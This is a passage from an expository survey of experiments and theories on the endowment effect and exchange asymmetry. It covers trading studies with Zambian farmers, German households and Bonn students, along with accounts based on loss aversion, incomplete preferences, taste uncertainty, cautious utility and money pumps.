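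Farmers who started with washing powder valued it about 50% more than farmers who started with cash did. These valuations were hypothetical, and farmers gave them after deciding whether to trade, so some may have been justifying their choice. Even so, a gap that large is difficult to attribute to indifference, which is another possible explanation for the farmers' choices, as it was for Knetsch's swap.

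### Poverty and higher stakes

The farmers traded more in the hungry season before the 2015 harvest, when the trading rate was 9 to 12 percentage points higher than after the 2014 harvest. After the 2015 harvest it was still 5 to 8 points above the 2014 level, although with full controls this difference was within sampling error. Hunger may therefore account for only part of the rise. Fehr and colleagues noted that the 2015 harvest was poor, which could explain why trading did not return to its 2014 level.

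Loans provide a more direct test because a separate trial had randomly selected villages to receive credit during the hungry season. Farmers who had received a loan of cash or maize two to three weeks earlier were about 18 percentage points less likely to trade than farmers in villages without loans. The estimate is imprecise, and the effect had largely disappeared by the fourth week after the loan. Trading rates did not clearly differ overall between villages with and without loans.

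To raise the stakes directly, the experimenters offered some farmers a solar lamp or its value in cash, about $14. That was more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income and over twenty times the value of the usual items. Trading rose by about 10 percentage points. Fehr and colleagues concluded that people pay more attention to a decision when a mistake would cost them more.

The loss-aversion account does not predict this result by itself. If both items become twenty times as valuable, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the comparison with *k*. A fixed cost of trading, such as awkwardness or the effort of thinking it over, would matter less as the stakes rose, so the lamp result better fits an explanation like Engelmann and Hollard's trade uncertainty. Alternatively, farmers' preferences may have varied more for lamps than for washing powder, leaving fewer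 farmers close enough to indifference for a small reluctance to decide whether they traded.

### Households in Germany

Fehr and Kübler ran the swap within a representative survey of German households between September 2018 and March 2019. Interviewers gave 2,807 respondents either a microfibre towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about €5, and offered a swap at the end. They followed procedures that Plott and Zeiler had recommended, including showing both items at the start. Of the towel owners, 37.6% traded, compared with 27.5% of the notebook owners, an exchange asymmetry of about 35 points.

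That is less than half of Knetsch's 79 points but close to the figures for everyday items in Zambia. By the same reasoning as for Knetsch's classes, between 35% and 62% of the Germans would have kept whichever item they received.

Interviewers told half of the respondents about the swap as soon as they handed over the item. The others had no reason to expect a swap, because the survey had never offered one before. If people choose the best plan, advance notice should have lowered the threshold from 1.5 to 1 and raised trading to about half. Instead, 32.4% traded with notice and 32.7% without. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from a decrease of 3.2 percentage points to an increase of 2.6, so notice is unlikely to have raised trading even modestly.

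Fehr and Kübler suggested that people may form their expectations almost as soon as they receive an item. About 23% of respondents asked on the spot to have the other item, and 73% of these later traded. Most of the rest may have decided to keep their item before the notice could influence them. Self-consistent plans allow for this, but the more freely the theory lets people choose their plans, the weaker the experiment is as evidence against it.

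The survey also measured loss aversion with hypothetical gambles that offered an even chance of winning €45 or losing between €5 and €55. People who turned down more of the gambles were no less likely to trade, with a correlation of 0.01. This is some evidence against the view that one general dislike of losses drives both choices. But about 94% of respondents rejected at least one gamble that was fair or better, so the measure may not have distinguished well between more and less loss-averse people. It is also possible that people who hate losing money do not mind giving up a towel.

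Trading did correlate with some larger decisions. People who swapped were 1.7 percentage points more likely to move house within the following year and 6.4 points more likely to own shares. Fehr and Kübler took this as a sign that a common process governs decisions to give something up, but they could not identify it.

The asymmetry is not universal, despite the similar results in Germany and Zambia. A 2022 study of exchange among the Kanak people of New Caledonia found that it disappeared in some cultural settings. In 2014, Coren Apicella and colleagues reported that Tanzanian hunter-gatherers with more exposure to markets showed a stronger endowment effect, the opposite of what List's results with card traders would suggest.

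### Loss-averse and gain-seeking people

In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (2026), Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues argued that earlier tests of expectations had wrongly assumed that everyone is loss-averse. Some people are gain-seeking, meaning they give a gain more weight than a loss of the same size (λ < 1). The formula for *k*(*p*) gives opposite predictions for the two types, so an average across both may show no effect. With η = 1, a 50% chance of forced exchange lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 1 for someone with λ = 2, who should become more willing to trade. It raises the threshold from 0.75 to 1 for someone with λ = 0.5, who should become less willing.

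They tested this with 1,024 people at the University of Bonn, in sessions in 2015 and 2018. In the first stage, each person found one of two objects in their cubicle, such as a thermos or a picnic mat. Participants said how much they liked and wanted each object, and which they would keep if they had to choose. The more a person favoured the object in front of them, compared with other participants, the higher their estimated λ. On this measure, 76% were loss-averse and 24% were gain-seeking.

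In the second stage, each person received one item from a different pair, such as a USB stick or a set of pens, and could offer to exchange it for the other. Some sessions had no forced exchange. In the others, there was a 50% chance that the exchange would happen whatever the person chose. About 38% chose to trade in either case, so the chance of a forced exchange made no difference on average.

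The effect of forced exchange varied with loss aversion (λ), which the average did not show. Campos-Mercade and colleagues fitted a line in which the effect on the trading rate, in percentage points, is −34 + 22λ. On this line, the rate falls by 23 points for a strongly gain-seeking person (λ = 0.5) and rises by 10 points for a loss-averse person (λ = 2). When they sorted people into fifteen bands by λ, the effect was negative in every gain-seeking band and positive in 6 of the 11 loss-averse bands.

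Differences in taste cannot easily explain this pattern, because the two stages used different objects. Politeness is not a good explanation either. Someone who praises whatever the experimenter provides might also refuse to trade it, which would explain why people with a high λ traded less when there was no forced exchange. But politeness would not explain why they traded more than the others when there was a 50% chance of forced exchange, as the expectations theory predicts.

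The results only partly fit the theory. The effect should change from negative to positive at λ = 1, but the fitted line crosses zero at about 1.5. At the median λ of 1.34, the theory predicts an increase, but the line shows a small decrease. Campos-Mercade and colleagues acknowledged that noisy measurement might explain the mismatch, or that the theory might be missing other influences, such as attention or attachment to the status quo.

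They also cautioned against relying on the exact distribution of λ, because they had estimated it from three unpaid answers per person and its spread depended heavily on an assumption about when people would rate two objects equally. Even with λ included, the model accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who traded.

A mixture of types could help reconcile the earlier findings. Different samples may contain different proportions of each type, and opposite responses could cancel out in the average, as they seem to have done in Bonn. Fehr and Kübler had looked for such a split and found none, but they had measured loss aversion with gambles. In a separate experiment on willingness to work, Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that loss aversion over gambles correlated at only 0.09 with loss aversion over work, and did not predict how people responded to changed expectations. Gambles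 may therefore have been the wrong way to measure loss aversion over towels and notebooks.

The mixture does not explain why the asymmetry survives a 50% chance of forced exchange. At that chance, *k*(*p*) equals 1 for any λ, so both loss-averse and gain-seeking people should take the item they prefer, and about half should trade. In Bonn only 38% did, which implies an asymmetry of about 24 points if half the participants started with each object. The mixture also does not explain the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices in Lausanne, which should have been equal at 50% for every type of person.

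## Whether refusing to trade shows incoherent preferences

For the purposes of Knetsch's experiment, a person's preferences are coherent if a single ranking explains all of their choices. The ranking must be complete, so for any two items the person prefers one or is indifferent. It must be transitive, so someone who prefers a mug to a pen and a pen to a chocolate bar also prefers the mug to the bar. It must also stay the same whichever item the person owns.

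Knetsch's experiment bears on whether preferences are complete and whether they are independent of ownership. It cannot reveal a failure of transitivity, because a cycle of strict preferences needs at least three items. Each student chose only once, so Knetsch saw no one reverse a choice. Any single choice fits some coherent ranking, since a student who keeps a mug may prefer it to the chocolate. The evidence comes from the group results, which suggest that at least 79% of the students would have kept whichever item they received. A strict ranking that ignores ownership cannot produce that result unless the procedure gave students a separate reason not to trade.

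*The art of the deal* describes an experiment in which the same 64 participants saw lottery tickets at various prices, both as buyers and as sellers. They chose to buy about 40% of the time, so with consistent preferences they should have sold about 60% of the time, but they sold 47% of the time. This inconsistency is much smaller than the one Knetsch found, and because the experiment involved prices, habits of bargaining may have contributed to it.

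### Knetsch's later tests

The 1989 result could fit a coherent ranking if people were indifferent between the mug and the chocolate bar. Knetsch tried to rule out indifference in an experiment he published in 1992 and described again in *Assumptions, Behavioural Findings and Applied Economics* (Knetsch, 1993). He gave one group mugs and offered each person a pen plus five cents in exchange. He gave the other group pens and offered each person a mug plus five cents. Anyone who found the mug and the pen equally good should have traded to get the five cents, but only 12% of the mug owners and 10% of the pen owners did. The share of people who ended up with a mug therefore differed by 78 percentage points between the groups.

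That rules out exact indifference, but the small bother of trading could still explain the refusals, because a student who finds the exchange slightly awkward may well turn down five cents.

Knetsch then examined transitivity using real exchanges of two goods and money. He described a pattern in which people would not give up A for B, B for C, or C for A. If each refusal expresses a strict preference, A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. In *Asymmetric Valuation of Gains and Losses and Preference Order Assumptions*, Knetsch (1995) presented the results as direct evidence against completeness, transitivity and dominance (the assumption that people prefer more to less).

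The charge of intransitivity holds only if the refusals express preferences within a single ranking. But the owner starts each comparison with a different item, and anyone who tends to keep what they hold will refuse all three trades. The three refusals therefore show much the same reluctance to trade as in 1989. A cycle of accepted trades would be a more serious sign of incoherence, but Knetsch's pattern contains no accepted trades.

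### A separate ranking for each starting point

Tversky and Kahneman's theory drops the assumption that preferences are independent of ownership and keeps the other assumptions. In *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, Munro and Sugden (2001) developed a simpler version in which a person has a complete and transitive ranking for every reference point. A student ranks the mug first when holding the mug and the bar first when holding the bar. The student would therefore refuse to trade either item for the other, which leaves a gap in the list of acceptable trades but not in either ranking.

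Munro and Sugden thought this behaviour might be short-sighted. In experiments, a few minutes of ownership is enough to shift the reference point. A student may therefore refuse the chocolate because the mug looks better, even though they would prefer the chocolate almost as soon as they had it. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler had found some evidence in 1995 that people fail to predict how owning something will change their preferences.

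In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), the economist Michael Mandler made the more basic point that this approach treats one person with two possible endowments as two different people. Many properties of preferences then can't be tested, and we can't judge whether a trade made the person better off, since their rankings before and after the trade may differ.

Munro and Sugden's model offers a partial answer. It assumes that no one will accept a series of trades that leads back to a starting point they had strictly preferred to leave. If indifference curves are also smooth, the rates at which a person would make very small trades from each starting point fit together into a single long-run ranking, which an economist could use to judge the person's welfare. This result is more useful for goods that people can trade in small amounts, such as coffee by the gram, than for one mug and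 one chocolate bar.

Some philosophers doubt that favouring the status quo is a fault. Nebel's *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* (2015) argues that it is fully rational in some cases, and considers the view that people have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist. That view is hard to apply to Knetsch's classroom experiment, because the mug continues to exist whoever takes it home.

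### Incomplete preferences

Mandler preferred to explain the refusals with preferences that never change but are incomplete. A person with incomplete preferences neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between the two for some pairs. If such a person keeps what they have whenever they cannot rank the alternatives, their behaviour is consistent with self-interest, and Mandler saw no reason why it should fade. Mandler later argued in *Economics without Preferences* that these gaps arise when goods provide different benefits rather than different amounts of the same one. A mug and a bar of chocolate are good for different things, and a student may have several views about the rate at which to trade one for the other.

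Economists and philosophers can distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference by making one option slightly better. Suppose a student values a chocolate bar at $5 but can place the mug's value only somewhere between $4 and $6. Adding 50 cents to the bar brings its value to $5.50, which is still within the mug's range, so the student remains undecided. Adding $1.50 brings it to $6.50, which is above the range, so the student prefers the chocolate. An indifferent student, who valued both items at exactly $5, would switch to the chocolate for an extra five cents.

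Knetsch's coin in effect tested whether a small bonus would get owners to trade, and most still refused. But a loss-averse owner with a threshold *k* of 1.5 would also have refused. A better test would use people who own neither item and call the two evenly matched. On the loss-aversion account, these people have a complete ranking, so adding a small bonus to one item should settle their choice. If their preferences are incomplete, they could remain undecided.

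Incomplete preferences do not by themselves explain why undecided people keep what they have instead of tossing a coin. One argument for keeping is that people who swap carelessly can lose money. The student in the example cannot rank the bar plus 50 cents against the mug, or the mug against the plain bar. A student who swaps freely might trade the bar and 50 cents for the mug, then trade the mug for the plain bar, and end up 50 cents poorer.

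But an equally careless student could just as easily make the trades in the other direction and end up 50 cents richer. The argument works only if there is a reason to expect bad sequences more often than good ones. There is one when the other party chooses which trades to offer, as a dealer does, but it hardly applies to a shop with a standing exchange policy.

Mild reluctance to trade might also explain the refusals without any gaps in people's preferences. If fear of regret or looking foolish is enough to stop an undecided person from trading, it should also stop someone who slightly prefers the other item. But the two explanations are compatible, since gaps would increase the number of people whom mild reluctance could stop from trading. Gaps would also fit the free trade in tokens, which are easy to compare with money.

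Gerasimou (2015) formalized this idea in a model of status quo bias. The model uses a single preference relation that has no cycles, may leave some pairs of options unranked and does not depend on a reference point. It also covers people who put off choosing. *Reference-dependent utility with shifting reference points and incomplete preferences* (2007) allows both incomplete preferences and reference points, in cases where the reference point is one of the available options and changes from decision to decision.

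A habit of keeping what one has does not easily explain how people treat items they dislike. Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2018), in *Reversing the endowment effect*, found that people who received an undesirable item tended to swap it for an equally undesirable one, in choices with real consequences. This happened only when participants had a limited ability to compare the options. Difficulty of comparison mattered, as Mandler's account suggests, but these people responded to it by trading rather than keeping. Perhaps people who cannot compare two items decide by whether they like the one they have.

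### Uncertain tastes

People may also hesitate because they do not know how much they will enjoy each item. Loomes, Orr and Sugden (2009), in *Taste uncertainty and status quo effects in consumer choice*, combined this uncertainty with loss aversion. In their model a person loses or gains enjoyment, rather than the item itself as in the original account.

*Consumption experience, choice experience and the endowment effect* (Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer, 2017) illustrates the model with two equally likely states. In one, item *x* gives an enjoyment of 1 and item *y* gives 0. In the other, the figures are reversed. Someone who owns *y* and swaps it for *x* is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1. With λ = 2 and η = 1, keeping *y* is worth 0.5 on average. Swapping is worth 0.5 in plain enjoyment, plus 0.5 for the possible gain, minus 1 for the possible loss, for a total of 0. The owner therefore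 keeps *y*, and by the same arithmetic an owner of *x* would keep *x*.

If the person knew the true state, the asymmetry would disappear. One item would give 1 and the other 0, and the person would choose the better item regardless of which one they owned. So people who find out what the goods are like should trade more.

Humphrey and colleagues tested this with 210 people at the University of Nottingham, using premium vegetable crisps and handmade lemonade that few of them were likely to have tried. Each person received either two packets of crisps and one bottle of lemonade, or one packet and two bottles, and could swap their bundle for the other. Some tasted both products first. Others received one item first, either at random or by their own choice, and then the rest of the bundle at random. A follow-up at the University of Exeter compared bundles with single items.

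| Experiment | People | Swapped | Exchange asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham, no tasting | 50 | 42% | 16 points |
| Nottingham, tasting first | 56 | 46% | 6 points |
| Nottingham, two steps, chance picked the first item | 52 | 23% | 54 points |
| Nottingham, two steps, participant picked the first item | 52 | 35% | 30 points |
| Exeter, bundles | 92 | 42% | 15 points |
| Exeter, single items | 92 | 36% | 28 points |

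People who tasted the products traded slightly more, but the group that did not taste them had no statistically significant asymmetry, so the experiment could not show whether tasting reduces such an asymmetry. Humphrey and colleagues attributed the lack of a significant asymmetry to the bundles, since a person who swaps still keeps some of each product. The Exeter figures fit this explanation, but the difference of 13 points between bundles and single items has a margin of error of about 24. The asymmetry was unexpectedly stronger among people who received their bundles in two steps, and neither taste uncertainty nor the simple threshold rule predicts this.

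In later experiments, published in 2022, people who could taste the chocolate no longer traded too little, and follow-up studies with modified designs replicated this result for swaps. In the main studies, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices shrank, mostly because fewer sellers named extreme prices, but it did not close. Evidently, people can know what a chocolate bar tastes like without knowing exactly how much money it is worth to them.

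This is good evidence that uncertainty about the goods contributes to the asymmetry, but it may not be the main cause. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, conjectured that uncertainty about trading is more important, and the effect of their forced trades fits that view. Direct measurements of loss aversion are inconclusive. In Nottingham, more loss-averse people traded less, but Humphrey and colleagues did not find this again in Exeter.

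### Caution among several valuations

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, kept the uncertainty without assuming loss aversion. In their Cautious Utility model, a person has several possible utility functions in mind and judges each option by the one that gives it the lowest value in money.

Suppose someone weighs gains and losses equally, thinks a mug may be worth $1 or $2, and judges each trade by its worst case. They will pay at most $1 for the mug, because it may be worth only that much. If they own it, they will accept no less than $2, because they may be giving up something worth that much.

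Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extended the approach to exchange asymmetries. To adapt their example to a swap, suppose the person also values a chocolate bar at exactly $1.50. Trading either item for the other would then gain or lose 50 cents, depending on whether the mug is worth $1 or $2. A cautious person focuses on the possible loss and refuses both swaps.

Someone with incomplete preferences and a habit of keeping what they have would also refuse to trade, so a single swap offer cannot distinguish them from a cautious person. But a cautious person's caution completes their ranking, which lets them compare any two changes from the reference point, even when they cannot keep their current item. Their preferences still depend on the starting point, because they evaluate changes from it and not final outcomes alone.

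Fehr and Kübler found in Germany that people who dislike risky bets are not especially reluctant to trade. The Cautious Utility model explains this better than loss aversion does, because it allows any correlation between dislike of risk and reluctance to trade. It also implies that the endowment effect should be larger for unfamiliar goods and smaller when people have better information. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cited literature reviews that support both predictions.

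The crisps and lemonade results fit the model less well. Humphrey and colleagues chose these items because they were unfamiliar, yet the asymmetry for single items was 28 points, less than the 35 points for towels and notebooks in Germany. The samples and procedures differed too much for this to be strong evidence. The model also has to account for people who favour the item they do not own. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues can describe them as incautious, judging each option by its most favourable valuation, but then the theory needs a way to predict who will be cautious.

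### Money pumps

Economists often argue that preferences should be coherent by pointing to the money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one but that together leave them worse off. Someone who would pay a cent to exchange A for B, another to exchange B for C and another to exchange C for A could spend three cents and end up with A again.

A student who refuses to trade either item for the other can't be money-pumped, because a money pump works only if the student accepts trades. An exploiter would have to pay the student to start trading. Suppose the student values the mug and the bar equally, at $5 each, and has a *k* of 1.5. They would want the bar plus $2.50 to give up the mug, and the mug plus $2.50 to give up the bar. Trading the mug for the bar and back would leave the student $5 richer.

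The student who refuses to trade can still miss out on something better, and such losses may matter more outside the classroom. Knetsch described car owners in New Jersey and Pennsylvania who could choose between a cheap insurance policy with restricted rights to damages and a much more expensive one with fewer restrictions. The cheap policy was the default in New Jersey and the expensive one was the default in Pennsylvania, and the overwhelming majority in each state kept the default. If drivers in the two states had similar, complete preferences, many of them were paying for the wrong policy, but if they could not rank the policies, it is less clear that they missed anything.

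The threshold rule also implies a more general result, though this comes from the model and not from an experiment. When λ is at least 1, so is *k*, which means every accepted swap leads to something at least as good and no series of swaps can end in something worse. If *k* is 1.5, an item reached after three swaps must be at least 3.375 times as good as the first.

This protection depends on the simple form of the rule. Munro and Sugden showed that Tversky and Kahneman's fuller theory allows cycles even for loss-averse people, because it assumes that each further unit lost hurts less than the one before. In their example, a person starts with one unit of good A and three of good B, and twice trades a unit of B for a unit of A, each time gaining 12 and losing 10. The person then trades two units of A for two units of B. This trade gains 17 and loses only 14, because losing the second unit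 of A adds just 1 to the loss from the first. The person is now back at the start, and would have paid a small fee for each trade. Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people behave like this, and they designed their own theory to exclude it.

Gain-seeking people, whose λ is below 1, can lose value through repeated swaps even under the simple rule. With λ = 0.5 and η = 1, *k* is 0.75, so the person will swap for anything at least three quarters as good as what they have. If the reference point resets after each swap and the person does not look ahead, they could trade an item worth 100 for one worth 75, then 56.25, then about 42, then about 32.

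If the reference point stayed at the original item, the decline would stop after one step. Holding the item worth 75 would then have a total value of 75 + 75 − 50 = 100, and trading it for the one worth 56.25 would lower the total to 62.5. Looking ahead would also protect the person, who could see that the series of offers would leave them worse off.

These sequences are also derived from the formula. The Bonn experiment that classed about a quarter of participants as gain-seeking did not test the sequences. In Knetsch's classes, at most 10% of the students would have swapped whichever item they received.
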